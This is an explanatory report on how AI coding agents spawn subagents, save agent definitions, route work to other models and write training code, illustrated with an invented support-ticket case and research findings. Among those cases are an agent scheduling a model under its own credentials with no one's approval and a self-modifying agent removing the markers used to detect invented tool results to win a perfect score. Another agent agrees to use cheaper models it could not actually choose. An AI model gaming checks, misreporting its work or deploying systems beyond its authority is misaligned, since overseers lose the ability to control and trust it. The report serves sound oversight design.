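# When AI agents delegate to subagents and when they create new AI systems

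## Models, agents and the actions in question

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal over several steps, using the result of each action to choose the next. Many companies use agents to write and repair software. These agents can now also start other agents, use other companies' models, and write and run code that trains a model. Anyone who sets rules for an agent therefore has to decide which of these actions count as creating another AI system and which are only ways of getting a job done. This first requires distinguishing the terms "model", "agent" and "system", which people use loosely and sometimes for the same thing.

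### Models and weights

A model is a trained neural network that turns an input, such as a page of text, into an output. Its weights are the numbers inside the network, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that store what the model has learned. A model on its own keeps no memory from one request to the next and does nothing in between. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes it as a "stateless inference engine".

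Legal and technical definitions often fail to distinguish clearly between a model and the product around it. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 policy and standards documents. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, and 43 of "AI model". For neural networks, they propose that the model consists of the trained parameters (the weights) and the architecture, and that the AI system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. A Chinese court had to make this distinction in the case of AlienChat, an application whose developers it convicted of producing obscene material. The court placed the fault with them, as developers of the system, because their components had led the underlying model to produce the material.

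### Scaffolds and agents

A model can carry out long tasks when the software around it supplies tools, memory and a loop in which to act. That software is called a scaffold or harness, and a model running in one is an agent. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives the popular formula, "agent = model + harness", and uses a literature search to explain how this works. The model reads its context, meaning all the text it currently has as input, and writes a structured request to search for a phrase. The model has no direct access to the search engine, so the harness picks out the request, runs the search and adds the result to the context. The model then continues writing, using the updated context.

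Writers name the parts of this software differently. Bui (2026), in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, an account of the open-source coding agent OpenDev, uses "scaffolding" for assembling the agent before the first prompt and "harness" for what runs afterwards. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, use "harness" for the software that runs the loop and "scaffold" for the tools and memory added to it. *SIA* (2026) uses both words for every fixed part of an agent other than the weights. That convention is the most useful here because it leaves two ways to change an agent. Training changes the weights, while editing the prompts, memory, tools or control logic changes only the scaffold.

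Changes to the scaffold can greatly change what an agent does. In OpenDev, the main agent and all its subagents are instances of a single class in the code, and the planning subagent differs from the main agent in little more than its prompt and shorter list of tools.

An agent works in a loop, which Reid and colleagues describe as repeatedly planning, acting and observing the outcome. They do not count a system without such a loop as an agent. "AI system" is a wider term. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it in its glossary as any setup that combines one or more models with other components to make an application people can use. A program that passes each incoming email through a model once to mark it as spam or not is an AI system but not an agent.

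### Subagents and agent definitions

When one agent starts another to do part of its task, the first is the parent agent and the second is a subagent. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, a guide to the company's coding agent, describes a subagent as a separate instance of Claude, Anthropic's model, that works in its own context window and returns only its result. A context window holds the text a model can read. Because the subagent's window is separate, the parent agent doesn't have to read everything the subagent looked at. Creating a subagent in this sense doesn't involve training or installing anything.

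An agent definition is a saved file or record that fixes an agent's instructions, model and tools so that someone can start the same agent again. In Claude Code, it is a text file with a name, a description, a system prompt (the standing instructions the agent receives at the start) and optional settings such as the model and permitted tools. Users can write the file themselves or ask Claude to write it. They can also pass in definitions when they launch the program, but those last only for that session.

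A subagent's definition can outlast a run of that subagent. *OpenSage* (2026) describes a system in which the parent agent creates subagents through a tool and can search a pool of existing ones before making more. When a subagent finishes, the software deletes the running copy but keeps the entry in the pool, so the subagent can be reused.

### Fine-tuning, training runs and checkpoints

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data. It changes the model's weights or adds a small set of new ones beside them. The code for fine-tuning is a text file, and it changes no model until a computer executes it. This execution, called the training run, usually produces a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the weights. Other software can load, copy and use the checkpoint long after the training run ends.

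Agents can already do this work well, though their ability is uneven. *Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) set agents six tasks in AI development. In one, each agent had 12 hours on four GPUs (the processors used for most training) to turn an existing model, GLM-4.7-Flash, into a better coding agent by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful attempts. The agents started from a minimal framework and had to build most of the training system themselves. A separate evaluator then loaded each submitted checkpoint into a fixed scaffold and tested it on 73 development tasks and 100 software problems that the agents had never seen. Another task was to write a complete coding harness from scratch in six hours. Anthropic's model Opus 5.5, running in Claude Code, matched or beat the human-built reference on all six tasks. The other ten agents averaged less than half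 its overall score.

### The support-ticket example

An invented case puts these pieces together. A company receives thousands of support tickets and wants its software to send each one to the right team. An engineer opens a session with a coding agent and asks it to improve the sorting. The agent then does the following:

- (a) It starts three read-only subagents to search the company's code for everything that handles tickets.
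- (b) It has another company's model label 5,000 old tickets with the team that should have received them.
- (c) It saves a definition for a reusable reviewer agent, which will check later changes to the sorting code.
- (d) It writes a script to fine-tune a small model on the labelled tickets.
- (e) It runs the script on one GPU and saves a checkpoint.
- (f) It schedules the new model to sort incoming tickets, under its own credentials, after the session ends.

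All six steps serve the engineer's request, and a capable human colleague might have taken similar ones. The steps differ in what they change, what remains afterward, who can stop them and whose permissions they use.

| Step | Do weights change? | What remains afterwards | Who can stop it | Whose permissions it uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Search subagents | No | Their findings, in the parent agent's context | The engineer, by ending the session | The parent agent's, without write access |
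| (b) Labelling | No | A file of 5,000 labels | The engineer, or the provider of the labelling model | The company's account with the provider |
| (c) Reviewer definition | No | A file from which others can start the reviewer | Anyone who can delete the file | Those available to whoever starts it later |
| (d) Script | No | A text file | Nothing is running yet | The parent agent's |
| (e) Training run | Yes | A checkpoint | Whoever controls the job on the GPU | The parent agent's access to the GPU and the tickets |
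| (f) Scheduled sorter | No further change | A working AI system, a schedule and a set of credentials | Whoever controls the scheduler or the credentials | Its own |

The columns do not match. Only step (e) changes any weights, but the checkpoint it produces, like the file from step (c), does nothing until somebody starts it. Step (f) changes no weights and has the most lasting effect on the company. An engineer can read the reviewer's definition from step (c) in a minute, but the checkpoint has to be tested because nobody can learn what it will do by reading its numbers.

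Reid and colleagues recommend that agents not borrow a user's credentials, and that each agent have its own identity, tied to a named person who answers for it. The separate credentials in step (f) let the sorter act without the engineer, but they would follow the spirit of that advice if the sorter also had a named owner. In the example, the agent set up the credentials itself, and no person has agreed to be the owner.

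### Why the boundary matters

A rule that covers step (a) would block ordinary work. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of coding agents, identifies five that can delegate to subagents. In one, OpenAI's Codex CLI, the model chooses when to start a subagent and what to give it. Reid and colleagues, who consulted Australian companies and startups, found that commercial coding agents routinely start workers in parallel, although deliberate coordination between agents was still rare elsewhere in business. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's statement of how its models should behave, nevertheless prohibits spawning sub-agents without explicit authorisation.

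Besides causing delay, having to approve every search subagent makes approval a reflex for the engineer. Reid and colleagues list this kind of decision fatigue among the ways human oversight fails. The request to schedule the sorter would arrive among dozens of harmless ones, and the engineer would probably approve it without looking closely. A rule that covers too many actions can therefore let step (f) through.

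A rule that misses step (f) would let an AI system start running without anyone having decided that it should. The sorter would read customers' messages every day and decide who sees them, and the engineer who closed the session might not know that it existed. This could happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, argue that current practice buries decisions about what an agent may do on its own inside prompts, tool descriptions and runtime policies. Somebody might have given the agent in the example access to the job scheduler only so that it could run tests overnight, and that access would also have let it deploy a model.

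Step (a) can also come to resemble step (f). Reid and colleagues describe a failure in which someone shuts down a supervising agent but its subagents keep running, with no one monitoring or controlling them. A search subagent with read-only tools could then do little harm beyond running up a bill, but one with permission to write and to spend money could do much more, even though both began as temporary helpers.

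The usual terms are of little use for writing rules. The sorter reads a ticket once and names a team, with no loop of planning and acting, so it is not an agent under the definition that Reid and colleagues use. A ban on creating agents, read literally, would cover the three search subagents but not the sorter. A ban on creating models would cover step (e), but the agent could avoid it by scheduling a model that the company had already downloaded. The word "create" is also imprecise. *When Child Inherits* (2026), a security paper, applies it to any subagent. Its formal definition adds the subagent to the set of agents as a new member with its own role, capabilities, memory mode and lifespan. Other possible tests, such as whether weights change or whether the result lasts beyond the session, would cover different steps.

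*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats delegation as a transfer of responsibility and authority as well as of tasks. The engineer's request, "Improve the sorting of support tickets", assigns a task but is vague about authority. It could be read as including permission to deploy the improved sorter, since sorting won't improve until the new model is in use, or as covering only a proposal and perhaps a tested model, with the company deciding whether to deploy it. The agent in the example acted on the first reading, which the request did not rule out.

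## How an agent spawns a subagent

The coding agent in the support-ticket example first started three subagents to search the company's code. An agent starts a subagent with a tool call, the same way it reads a file or runs a test. The call starts another run of a model. Systems differ in what the new run receives from its parent and in what happens to it after it finishes.

### One spawn, step by step

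OpenAI offers spawning as a beta feature of its API. When a developer turns the feature on in a request, OpenAI adds instructions for starting other agents to the context of the first agent, which is named `/root`. The developer can add to these instructions but can't edit or remove them.

The root agent starts a subagent by calling a tool named `spawn_agent`. The call contains a short name for the task, a message describing it, and a setting, `fork_turns`, that controls how much of the parent's conversation the child receives. OpenAI's servers execute the call without involving the developer's software and return the child's full name. This name is the parent's name followed by the task name, like a file path. For example, if `/root/reviewer` starts a subagent for a task named `tester`, the new agent is `/root/reviewer/tester`.

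A subagent's context begins with OpenAI's standing instructions for subagents, the parent's message and whatever part of the conversation the parent passed on. The subagent runs on the same model as the parent and can use every tool that the developer's request made available. If a customer-service agent that can issue refunds starts a subagent to look up the returns policy, the subagent can issue refunds too. The developer does have one check, because its own software has to run any tools it has defined, and each call includes the name of the agent that made it.

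The parent can do other work while the child runs. Five more tools let agents send a message, assign further work, wait for updates, interrupt another agent or list all the agents in the tree. The developer receives a record of which agent wrote to which, such as `/root` to `/root/reviewer`, but OpenAI encrypts the text of the messages, including the original assignment.

When the child writes its final answer, OpenAI's software delivers that answer to the parent. The root agent combines the answers it has received and replies to the user. None of the six tools deletes an agent, and a parent can give a finished subagent another task.

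By default, a Claude Code subagent sees none of the parent's conversation, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*. It starts with its own system prompt, a task message that Claude writes and, in most cases, the project's standing instructions. This keeps the subagent's context short, but the parent must include everything that matters in the task message. If customers can also open tickets by email and the message omits that, a search subagent might never look at the email code. Claude can instead start a "fork", a subagent that inherits the whole conversation along with the parent's model and tools.

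Permissions can also pass from parent to child. OpenAI's *Subagents* explained in June 2026 that a child in Codex inherits the parent's sandbox, which limits what its commands can reach. The user's choices during the session also override the settings in the child's own definition, so a user who relaxes the approval rules for one job relaxes them for every subagent started afterwards. OpenDev narrows access by removing forbidden tools from the list it gives a subagent, Bui explains, so the model has no description of them.

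Anthropic also limits what agents can authorise among themselves. A subagent in Claude Code follows directions from the agent that launched it, but no agent's message can count as the user's approval of a pending request or change a subagent's permission settings. Claude Code also marks each returned result as coming from the subagent, without the user's authority. For example, a search subagent's report that a file is safe to delete doesn't give the parent agent permission to delete it.

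### A formal model of spawning

The formal model of such systems in *When Child Inherits* makes it possible to state exactly what a spawn changes. A network has a set A of agents, including the main agent a₀, and a set E of links from parents to children. Each agent a has a role ρ(a), such as planning or retrieval, which determines the tools and services the agent may use, τ(ρ(a)). Each agent also has a set of capabilities κ(a), which can include spawning a child, terminating one, delegating a task, using memory, exchanging messages with other agents and talking to the user.

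An agent a may spawn only if spawn ∈ κ(a), meaning that its capabilities include spawning. When it creates a new agent b, the network changes as follows:

A ← A ∪ {b}

E ← E ∪ {(a, b)}

When agent a spawns subagent b, b joins the set of agents, and a new link connects a to b. Under the model's assumption that every subagent has exactly one parent, the links form a tree with the main agent at its root, and a single path leads from the main agent to any subagent.

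The new agent's memory mode determines whether it inherits all of its parent's memory, a selected part of it, or none. A Claude Code fork inherits everything, while `fork_turns` lets a parent in OpenAI's system choose how much to pass on. The agent's lifespan is either one-time, for a single or bounded task, or persistent, for a continuing responsibility. The three search subagents in the ticket example are one-time.

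The model then defines three invariants, conditions that a correct system must never break. Here m(a) is the memory that agent a can access, σ(a, b) is the part of m(a) that a selects for b, and ⊆ means "contains nothing beyond".

| What the invariant limits | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | m(b) ⊆ m(a) with full inheritance; m(b) ⊆ σ(a, b) with partial inheritance; m(b) ⊆ ∅ with none | A child can access no more of its parent's memory than its mode allows |
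| Resources | Access(b) ⊆ τ(ρ(b)) | A subagent can use only the tools and services that its role permits |
| Termination | Terminate(a, b) ⇒ kill ∈ κ(a) ∧ ((a, b) ∈ E ∨ a = a₀) | An agent may terminate another only if it has that capability and is either the other's direct parent or the main agent |

The memory rule makes sense only as a rule about what a child inherits from its parent. If the rule were read literally, a child that inherited no memory couldn't remember even its own task.

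The resource invariant leaves a larger gap because a child's access depends on its own role, not on its parent's access. A parent that can only read files could spawn a child whose role allows it to write them, and this would break none of the three invariants. To prevent this, a designer would have to add a fourth condition, Access(b) ⊆ Access(a), which limits a child's access to what its parent has. OpenAI's system satisfies this condition for the developer's tools because parent and child have the same ones.

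The termination invariant restricts who may stop an agent, but does not require anyone to stop it. A system could obey it and still allow the failure Reid and colleagues describe, in which subagents keep running after someone shuts down their supervisor. OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, handles this case when a user explicitly cancels an agent that coordinates others, by passing the cancellation down to all its descendants (*Nested sub-agents and authentication*).

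### How quickly the tree grows

Subagents that can spawn make the tree grow fast. If every agent starts b children and the tree goes down d levels, the total number of subagents is

N = b + b² + … + bᵈ

If each agent spawns three subagents, three levels of delegation produce 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 subagents, and five levels produce 363. In the tree of 39, only three subagents report to the agent the user is talking to, and the other 36 report to other subagents.

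Developers restrict this growth with a depth limit, which sets how many levels the tree can have below the main agent, and a concurrency limit, which sets how many subagents can run at once. The defaults vary a good deal.

| System | Levels of subagents allowed by default | Subagents at once by default |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's multi-agent interface | No fixed limit | 3 |
| Codex (June 2026) | 1 | 6 open threads |
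| Claude Code | 3 | 20 |
| OpenClaw | 5 | 8 in total, and 5 for each parent |

A system can enforce the depth limit by withholding the means to spawn. In Claude Code, an ordinary subagent at the lowest permitted level doesn't receive the tool for starting others, so it has to do the work itself. OpenClaw does much the same.

The concurrency limit is weaker than it seems because a parent can start a new subagent whenever one finishes. A parent limited to three at once can still start 39 in thirteen batches. Neither OpenAI's multi-agent interface nor Anthropic's Claude Code limits the total number of subagents. Claude Code can also exceed its concurrency limit, because it resumes finished subagents without checking for a free slot.

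The total number of subagents is harder to predict when subagents can create their own. OpenAI advises Codex users to keep the depth limit at one level unless they specifically need more, because otherwise a broad instruction to delegate can be repeated at every level. "Split this up and give each part to a subagent" is a reasonable instruction for one agent, but if each subagent receives the same instruction and can follow it, each may create several more.

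### What passes from parent to child

A tree of agents shows which agent started which, but not which one is accountable for the work. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes a framework in which authority, responsibility and accountability all pass to whoever takes on the task. In the ticket example, a search subagent has the authority to read the code and the responsibility to find every part that handles tickets. It is also accountable, meaning it has to answer for the outcome if the search misses something.

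Under the framework's rule of privilege attenuation, an agent that delegates part of its task should pass on only the permissions that part needs. This is stricter than the condition Access(b) ⊆ Access(a), which would let a parent give a child all of its permissions. The refund example above meets that condition but breaks the attenuation rule, because looking up a returns policy doesn't require permission to issue refunds. The framework also suggests separate permissions for what an agent may grant to others, because an agent can be competent at a task without being able to judge which other agents to trust.

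A parent agent remains accountable for the work it delegates. If A delegates to B and B delegates part of the work to C, then C answers to B, and B still answers to A for the whole task, including C's part. B has to check C's work and give A signed evidence that it did so. A checks B's own work and then whether B checked C's properly. A therefore doesn't have to inspect every agent below it, but its assurance depends on how well B checks C's work.

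In a long chain, the person at the top can't realistically audit what happens several steps down. The framework addresses this with a "liability firebreak", a point fixed in advance at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything below it or stop and ask the human for renewed authority. If a company had put one before the last step of the ticket example, the agent would have had to stop and ask before scheduling the new sorter.

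The first option at a firebreak, accepting liability, is hard to apply to subagents like these. The framework is designed for markets in which agents working for different owners make contracts, post bonds and seek compensation from one another. Three search subagents running on one company's account have no money to post and no separate owner to sue, so any liability the parent accepts falls on the company, which was already liable. Stopping to ask a human still works. The framework also allows for tasks so low in risk, uncertainty and duration that negotiating and verifying them would be expected to take more effort than they are worth. A read-only search is plausibly one of these.

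The framework also borrows the idea of "span of control" from the study of human organisations, where it means how many subordinates one manager can oversee. The framework leaves open how many agents a person can supervise without tiring or missing errors, and treats the answer as dependent on the task. An engineer could probably read three search reports carefully, but few would read 39.

### When nobody in the team checks the whole

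Responsibility for a result might get lost among agents, as it can among people. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving the same job to one agent and to a team of nine. In the team, a project manager divided the work into eight parts, and eight coders each took one. All nine ran on the same model, and the coders had no direct contact with one another. The researchers repeated the comparison with five Anthropic models, usually running each arrangement about 30 times.

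In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. They received 400 synthetic patient records, and the researchers tested the finished program on 100 others, 28 of which were sepsis cases. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of the cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. It couldn't do both, because treatment cost $4,000 a patient and catching 95% of the cases meant treating at least 27 people, which alone exceeded the budget. The agents therefore had to choose between savings and safety, which the researchers measured as the share of sepsis cases the program caught.

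In a second task, the agents built a program to recommend 50 news articles. The most-viewed articles were mostly misinformation, so the agents again had to choose, this time between recommending popular articles and avoiding misinformation. The safety score was the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation. On both tasks, the teams' programs were less safe on average than the single agents' programs, but the size of the gap differed greatly between the tasks.

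| Model | Sepsis: team's shortfall in percentage points | News: team's shortfall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A company could not have predicted either result by testing the model alone, and could not have predicted the second result from the first.

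The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. They had another model read every agent's transcript and record whether anyone had tested the finished program on real data, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Coders in a team tended to work only on their own parts. On the sepsis task, at least one agent noticed the harm in only about 27% of the unmodified teams' runs, averaged across the models. Single agents led those teams by an average of 24 percentage points across the five models, but the lead fell to 4 points when the researchers controlled for testing, noticing and fixing.

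Diffusion of responsibility explains the sepsis results well, but not the news results, where the same analysis accounted for only 16% of the gap and that figure was not statistically significant. Even for sepsis, the researchers do not treat the share of the gap explained as proof of cause, because they observed how much testing the agents did rather than assigning it. The evidence for differences between arrangements is stronger, because the researchers assigned runs to arrangements at random.

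The researchers tried several remedies that did not reliably close the gap: a group chat, having agents review one another's work, asking the reviewers to look specifically for safety problems, and telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole. On the sepsis task, the most effective single change was to make one coder the safety lead, with responsibility for the finished program and permission to change any file. This raised the average safety score by 26 points over the unmodified team. A document of safety requirements, which the manager wrote before dividing the work, added 15 points on its own. Agents given the document did not test more, but it apparently made them more cautious within their own parts. Together, the two changes added 32 points, enough to bring the teams up to the level of the single agents.

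The combination was also the most reliable remedy on the news task, although it recovered only about 9 of the 12 points by which the teams trailed the single agents on average. The lead alone made almost no difference there. In a third set of tests, on writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead raised the ethical conduct score of Opus 4.1 teams above the single agent's.

Srinivasan and colleagues used only Anthropic's models and set up their teams in advance. A parent that spawns subagents spontaneously usually has to combine their results itself, so it might notice that they don't fit together. The study's results have little bearing on three read-only searches and apply more directly to a parent that divides up the building of a product and accepts the parts. Telling every agent to be responsible did not reliably work, but giving one agent both the duty and the power to fix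 problems worked better. This supports the emphasis in *Intelligent AI Delegation* on transferring authority together with responsibility.

### Whether a large team is still only delegation

If the coding agent had started 39 subagents to search the code instead of three, it would still have been delegating. Each subagent would have been a run of an existing model, working on part of the engineer's request. No weights would have changed, and the company would have been left with a longer list of findings. Running more subagents costs more and is harder to supervise, but a limit on depth or on the total number of subagents would address those problems more directly than a rule about creating AI systems.

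The sepsis results give some reason to doubt this. Nine runs of Mythos Preview working as a team behaved so differently from a single run that testing one agent would not have reliably predicted what the team would do. If an AI system is a model together with the software that puts it to use, then the division into roles is part of the system, and whoever designed the team arguably made a new one. But much smaller changes also alter behaviour. The safety document, a text file written by the manager, raised the team's score by 15 points, and few people would say that writing it created another AI system. The better conclusion is that a team needs to be tested as a team before anyone relies on it.

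A subagent's lifespan and how much control its parent has over it matter more than the number of subagents. A one-time subagent remains part of its parent's task if it has no more access than the parent and the parent can stop it. But even a single persistent subagent with its own credentials can keep acting after that task ends. The number of subagents matters indirectly, because it affects whether the user notices a persistent one. In a tree of 39 subagents, other subagents start 36 of them, so the user is unlikely to notice if one is persistent. A parent can reduce that risk by not letting its children start persistent agents, even if it lets them start temporary ones.

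A team's design can also be reused after its original agents have stopped running. Magelab, the software that Srinivasan and colleagues built for their experiments, sets up a team from a single text file containing each agent's role, prompt, tools and connections. An agent could write a file describing a team of nine for one job, and anyone who had the file could use it to start an identical team for another.

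## Configuring other models and saving agents for later use

Like the file that describes a team, the reviewer definition from step (c) of the ticket example can outlast the agent that wrote it. In Claude Code, it might look like this:

```
---
name: ticket-reviewer
description: Reviews changes to the ticket-sorting code. Use proactively.
tools: Read, Grep, Glob, Bash
model: opus
---
You review changes to the code that sorts support tickets.
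Report any change that could send a ticket to the wrong team.
```

### What an agent definition contains

According to Anthropic, only the name and description are required, and the text below the second row of dashes becomes the system prompt. Besides the model and tools, optional fields can limit the number of turns, connect the agent to outside services or give it a memory. If the author leaves out the model or the list of tools, the reviewer inherits them from the session that starts it. Claude Code ignores field names it doesn't recognise without reporting an error, so if the author misspells `disallowedTools`, the field that removes tools, the reviewer keeps the tools it was supposed to lose.

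The reviewer in the example file could change files by running shell commands through Bash, even though the file lists tools for reading and searching but none for editing.

The file's location determines who can use it. Anthropic lists five places, ranked in case two agents have the same name.

| Location of the definition | Who can use the agent | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation's managed settings | Everyone in the organisation | 1 |
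| An option given when starting Claude Code | That session only | 2 |
| The project's agents folder | Anyone working in the project | 3 |
| The user's own agents folder | That user, in every project | 4 |
| A plugin | Anyone who has enabled the plugin | 5 |

Anthropic recommends keeping project definitions under version control with the code. If the coding agent saved the reviewer as a project definition and someone committed the file, every colleague who downloaded the project would get it. Claude can also delegate to an agent on its own when a task fits the agent's description, and a phrase such as "use proactively" in the description encourages it to do so. The reviewer could therefore check the work of a colleague who had never heard of it.

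An agent that can write to this folder can also change existing agents. Claude Code usually picks up an edited definition within seconds and uses it for the next delegation. A project file named `Explore` replaces the built-in search agent of that name. A rule about step (c) therefore needs to cover edits as well as new files.

The file alone doesn't show what the reviewer will be allowed to do, because the session can override it, as in Codex. If a colleague's session accepts file edits automatically, it also accepts the reviewer's edits automatically. As partial protection against files from strangers, Claude Code won't run scripts attached to a project's definition, or connect to services that the definition sets up, until the user has marked the folder as trusted.

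The model can change as well. The word `opus` names a family of models, so the same file can start a different model after Anthropic releases a new version. Companies also withdraw models. In its release notes for 31 July 2026, OpenAI told Codex users who sign in through ChatGPT to update any custom agents and scheduled tasks that used GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.4 mini, because it would withdraw both models from Codex for those users a month later. An agent's behavior may therefore change after a person approves its definition, even if the instructions stay the same.

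### The same agent again or a different one

ZeroClaw, an agent framework, has one tool for running the same agent again and another for handing work to a different agent. ZeroClaw Labs' *Delegation & SubAgents* compares them in detail.

| | `spawn_subagent` | `delegate` |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The parent's | That of another configured agent |
| Model | The parent's, with no way to switch | The other agent's |
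| Permissions | The parent's, or fewer | The other agent's, within the same risk profile |
| Levels allowed | 1 | 3 by default |
| Can the parent carry on meanwhile? | No | Yes, in background mode |

An agent that calls `spawn_subagent` starts a copy of itself in a separate conversation. Anything the copy writes to memory goes into the original agent's memory. The two share one budget for actions and spending, so an agent can't exceed its hourly limit by starting copies.

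The `delegate` tool passes work to an agent already in ZeroClaw's configuration, perhaps one that runs on a more suitable model. ZeroClaw forbids this by default. If the operator allows it, both agents must have the same risk profile (a named set of permissions). Otherwise an agent could ask a less restricted one to do what it isn't allowed to do itself.

Neither `spawn_subagent` nor `delegate` writes a new agent definition. A ban on "creating agents" would probably still cover `spawn_subagent`, because it starts a new run, but not `delegate`, because the other agent already exists. Yet delegation changes more, because it moves the work to a different model with a different identity.

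OpenAI's Agents API, announced as a public beta in the company's release notes for 10 September 2026, separates saving an agent from starting one. One command creates a "reusable agent", a record with its own ID, instructions, model and tools that the developer can update or delete later. When an agent spawns a subagent during a session, the API logs an event with the spawning agent's ID, the task and any model it requested, according to OpenAI's *Agents*. A company could require approval for saving an agent but not for spawning a subagent, without having to judge what either agent is for.

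### When one model assigns work to another

Developers often combine models to save money, with a strong model planning the work and a cheaper one doing the routine parts. *OpenSage* tested this on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out through a command line. Google's Gemini 3 Pro planned and reviewed the work, and created subagents that ran on OpenAI's smaller GPT-5 Mini. The pair did much better than GPT-5 Mini alone and about as well as the full GPT-5, and cost less than using Gemini 3 Pro for everything.

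According to OpenAI, a definition file in Codex could already name a model for a subagent in June 2026. The following month, after OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6, users complained that their subagents were not running on the models named in these files. In the forum thread *5.6 Custom agent profile + model selector not functioning*, one user described how the main agent had agreed to give simple work to two saved agents with cheaper models. A couple of hours later, the user's weekly allowance had fallen from 100% to 69%, and the session logs showed that every subagent had run on the main agent's expensive model. Users in another thread, *Codex cli can no longer spawn subagents with specific models or reasoning*, traced the problem to a new version of the spawning tool, which by default had no field for choosing a model.

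By September, OpenAI's documentation described three ways to choose the model (in the prompt, in a default setting or in the agent's own file) and gave their order of precedence. The main agent in this episode had agreed to do something it had no way to do, which is a good reason to check the software's logs to see which model ran and not to rely on the main agent's account.

Products also differ in which choice of model takes precedence. In Codex, a model named in the agent's file overrides one that the parent requests, while in Claude Code, a model that Claude chooses when it starts the subagent overrides the file. Codex's order is safer if a company has tested the ticket reviewer on one model and wants to keep it on that model. An administrator of Claude Code can get a similar result by restricting which models are available or by forcing all subagents onto a single model.

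According to its documentation, Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba's Qwen team, also lets an agent's definition file name another provider's model, and then looks for that provider's credentials in the environment variables. Changing one line in that file could therefore start sending a company's code to a second provider, through an account the company opened for another purpose.

Step (b) of the example also uses another company's model. The simplest way to label 5,000 tickets is a script that sends each ticket to the model, prompts it to name the team that should have received the ticket, and writes the answer to a file. Each request is a single pass with no loop, so the script starts no agents. A coding agent could also label the tickets with subagents. In June 2026, Codex had an experimental tool that read a spreadsheet, started one worker for each row and collected the answers in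 a new spreadsheet. It would have started 5,000 subagents for this task, six at a time by default.

Both methods give the company a file of 5,000 labels, although a rule that counted agents would treat the two methods very differently. The more important questions about step (b) are whether the company may send customers' messages to that provider, whether the provider's terms allow training on the answers, and whether the labels are correct. Mistakes in the labels would carry over into any model the company fine-tunes on them.

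### Agents that design their own subagents

In Claude Code and Codex, subagents usually follow definitions that a person wrote or asked for. OpenSage lets the parent agent design a new kind of subagent during a task if it decides it needs one.

In one test, GPT-5 had to exploit a known flaw in libarchive, a library for reading compressed files, by writing an archive that would crash it. GPT-5's first attempt didn't cause a crash, and the process then went as follows:

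1. The parent called a tool for creating agents and specified a subagent named `gdb_helper`, with instructions and a set of debugging tools. Such a request can also specify the model and the starting memory.
2. OpenSage turned the specification into an object in its program and put it in the pool of available subagents.
3. The parent called `gdb_helper` by name and asked which path the program had actually taken. OpenSage ran a copy of the stored subagent.
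4. The subagent paused the program at chosen points and reported what it found. The parent used the report to see where the program had departed from the expected path, corrected the archive and produced the crash.

The parent could then call `gdb_helper` from the pool again for the next debugging problem. A parent can also have several subagents from the pool attempt the same task with different plans, and OpenSage combines their answers.

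This test came from CyberGym, a benchmark with 1,507 real flaws in C and C++ programs. OpenSage solved 60.2% of the problems using GPT-5. OpenHands, another agent framework, solved 39.4% with the same model at a higher effort setting. The gap doesn't show how much the ability to create subagents helped, because OpenSage also supplied specialised security tools.

The researchers therefore removed features one at a time on 300 of the problems. Without the ability to create subagents, OpenSage solved substantially fewer. The main agent's context also filled up more often, so the software had to condense it an average of 13.1 times per problem, up from 6.4. This fits the idea that subagents help by keeping details out of the main agent's context. OpenSage had several subagents attempt the same task on only 27 of the 300 problems, where doing so raised the number solved by 15%.

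OpenSage's results on other benchmarks are weaker evidence about creating agents. It scored 78.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, but the researchers had switched off subagent creation for that run. It solved 59.0% of 266 Python problems from SWE-Bench Pro, which tests longer programming tasks, while SWE-agent solved 40.2% with the same model. The researchers had told OpenSage's agent to start a subagent that explored the code and saved notes, and they credit the improvement to OpenSage's memory system.

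GPT-5 also made mistakes as a designer. It once tried to call a subagent named `generic_consultant` that didn't exist. In another case, it created a subagent to analyse code by reading it, but also gave it tools for running and attacking the program. The subagent kept to its instructions and caused no harm. Newer models may well make fewer such errors, but the second kind would be easy to miss because a subagent with too many permissions can still do its job well.

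### Agents that rewrite their own scaffold

An agent can also change its own scaffold. An early example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues presented in 2025. They started with a simple coding agent that edited its own source code while its underlying model stayed fixed. The researchers' software tested each new version on programming problems. Versions that still worked went into an archive, and later rounds could build on any of them. After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50% of a subset of problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, compared with 20% for the original. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

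The researchers also tried to use the method to stop agents from inventing the results of tool calls. One version of the agent got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect invented results. Checks on an agent are therefore safer in software that the agent can't edit.

The harness that Opus 5.5 wrote for Zhou and colleagues showed that agents have since become much better at this kind of work. OpenSage's agents add to their scaffolds during a task. On the 300 CyberGym problems, they wrote 39 tools, including programs that generate malformed files in a particular format.

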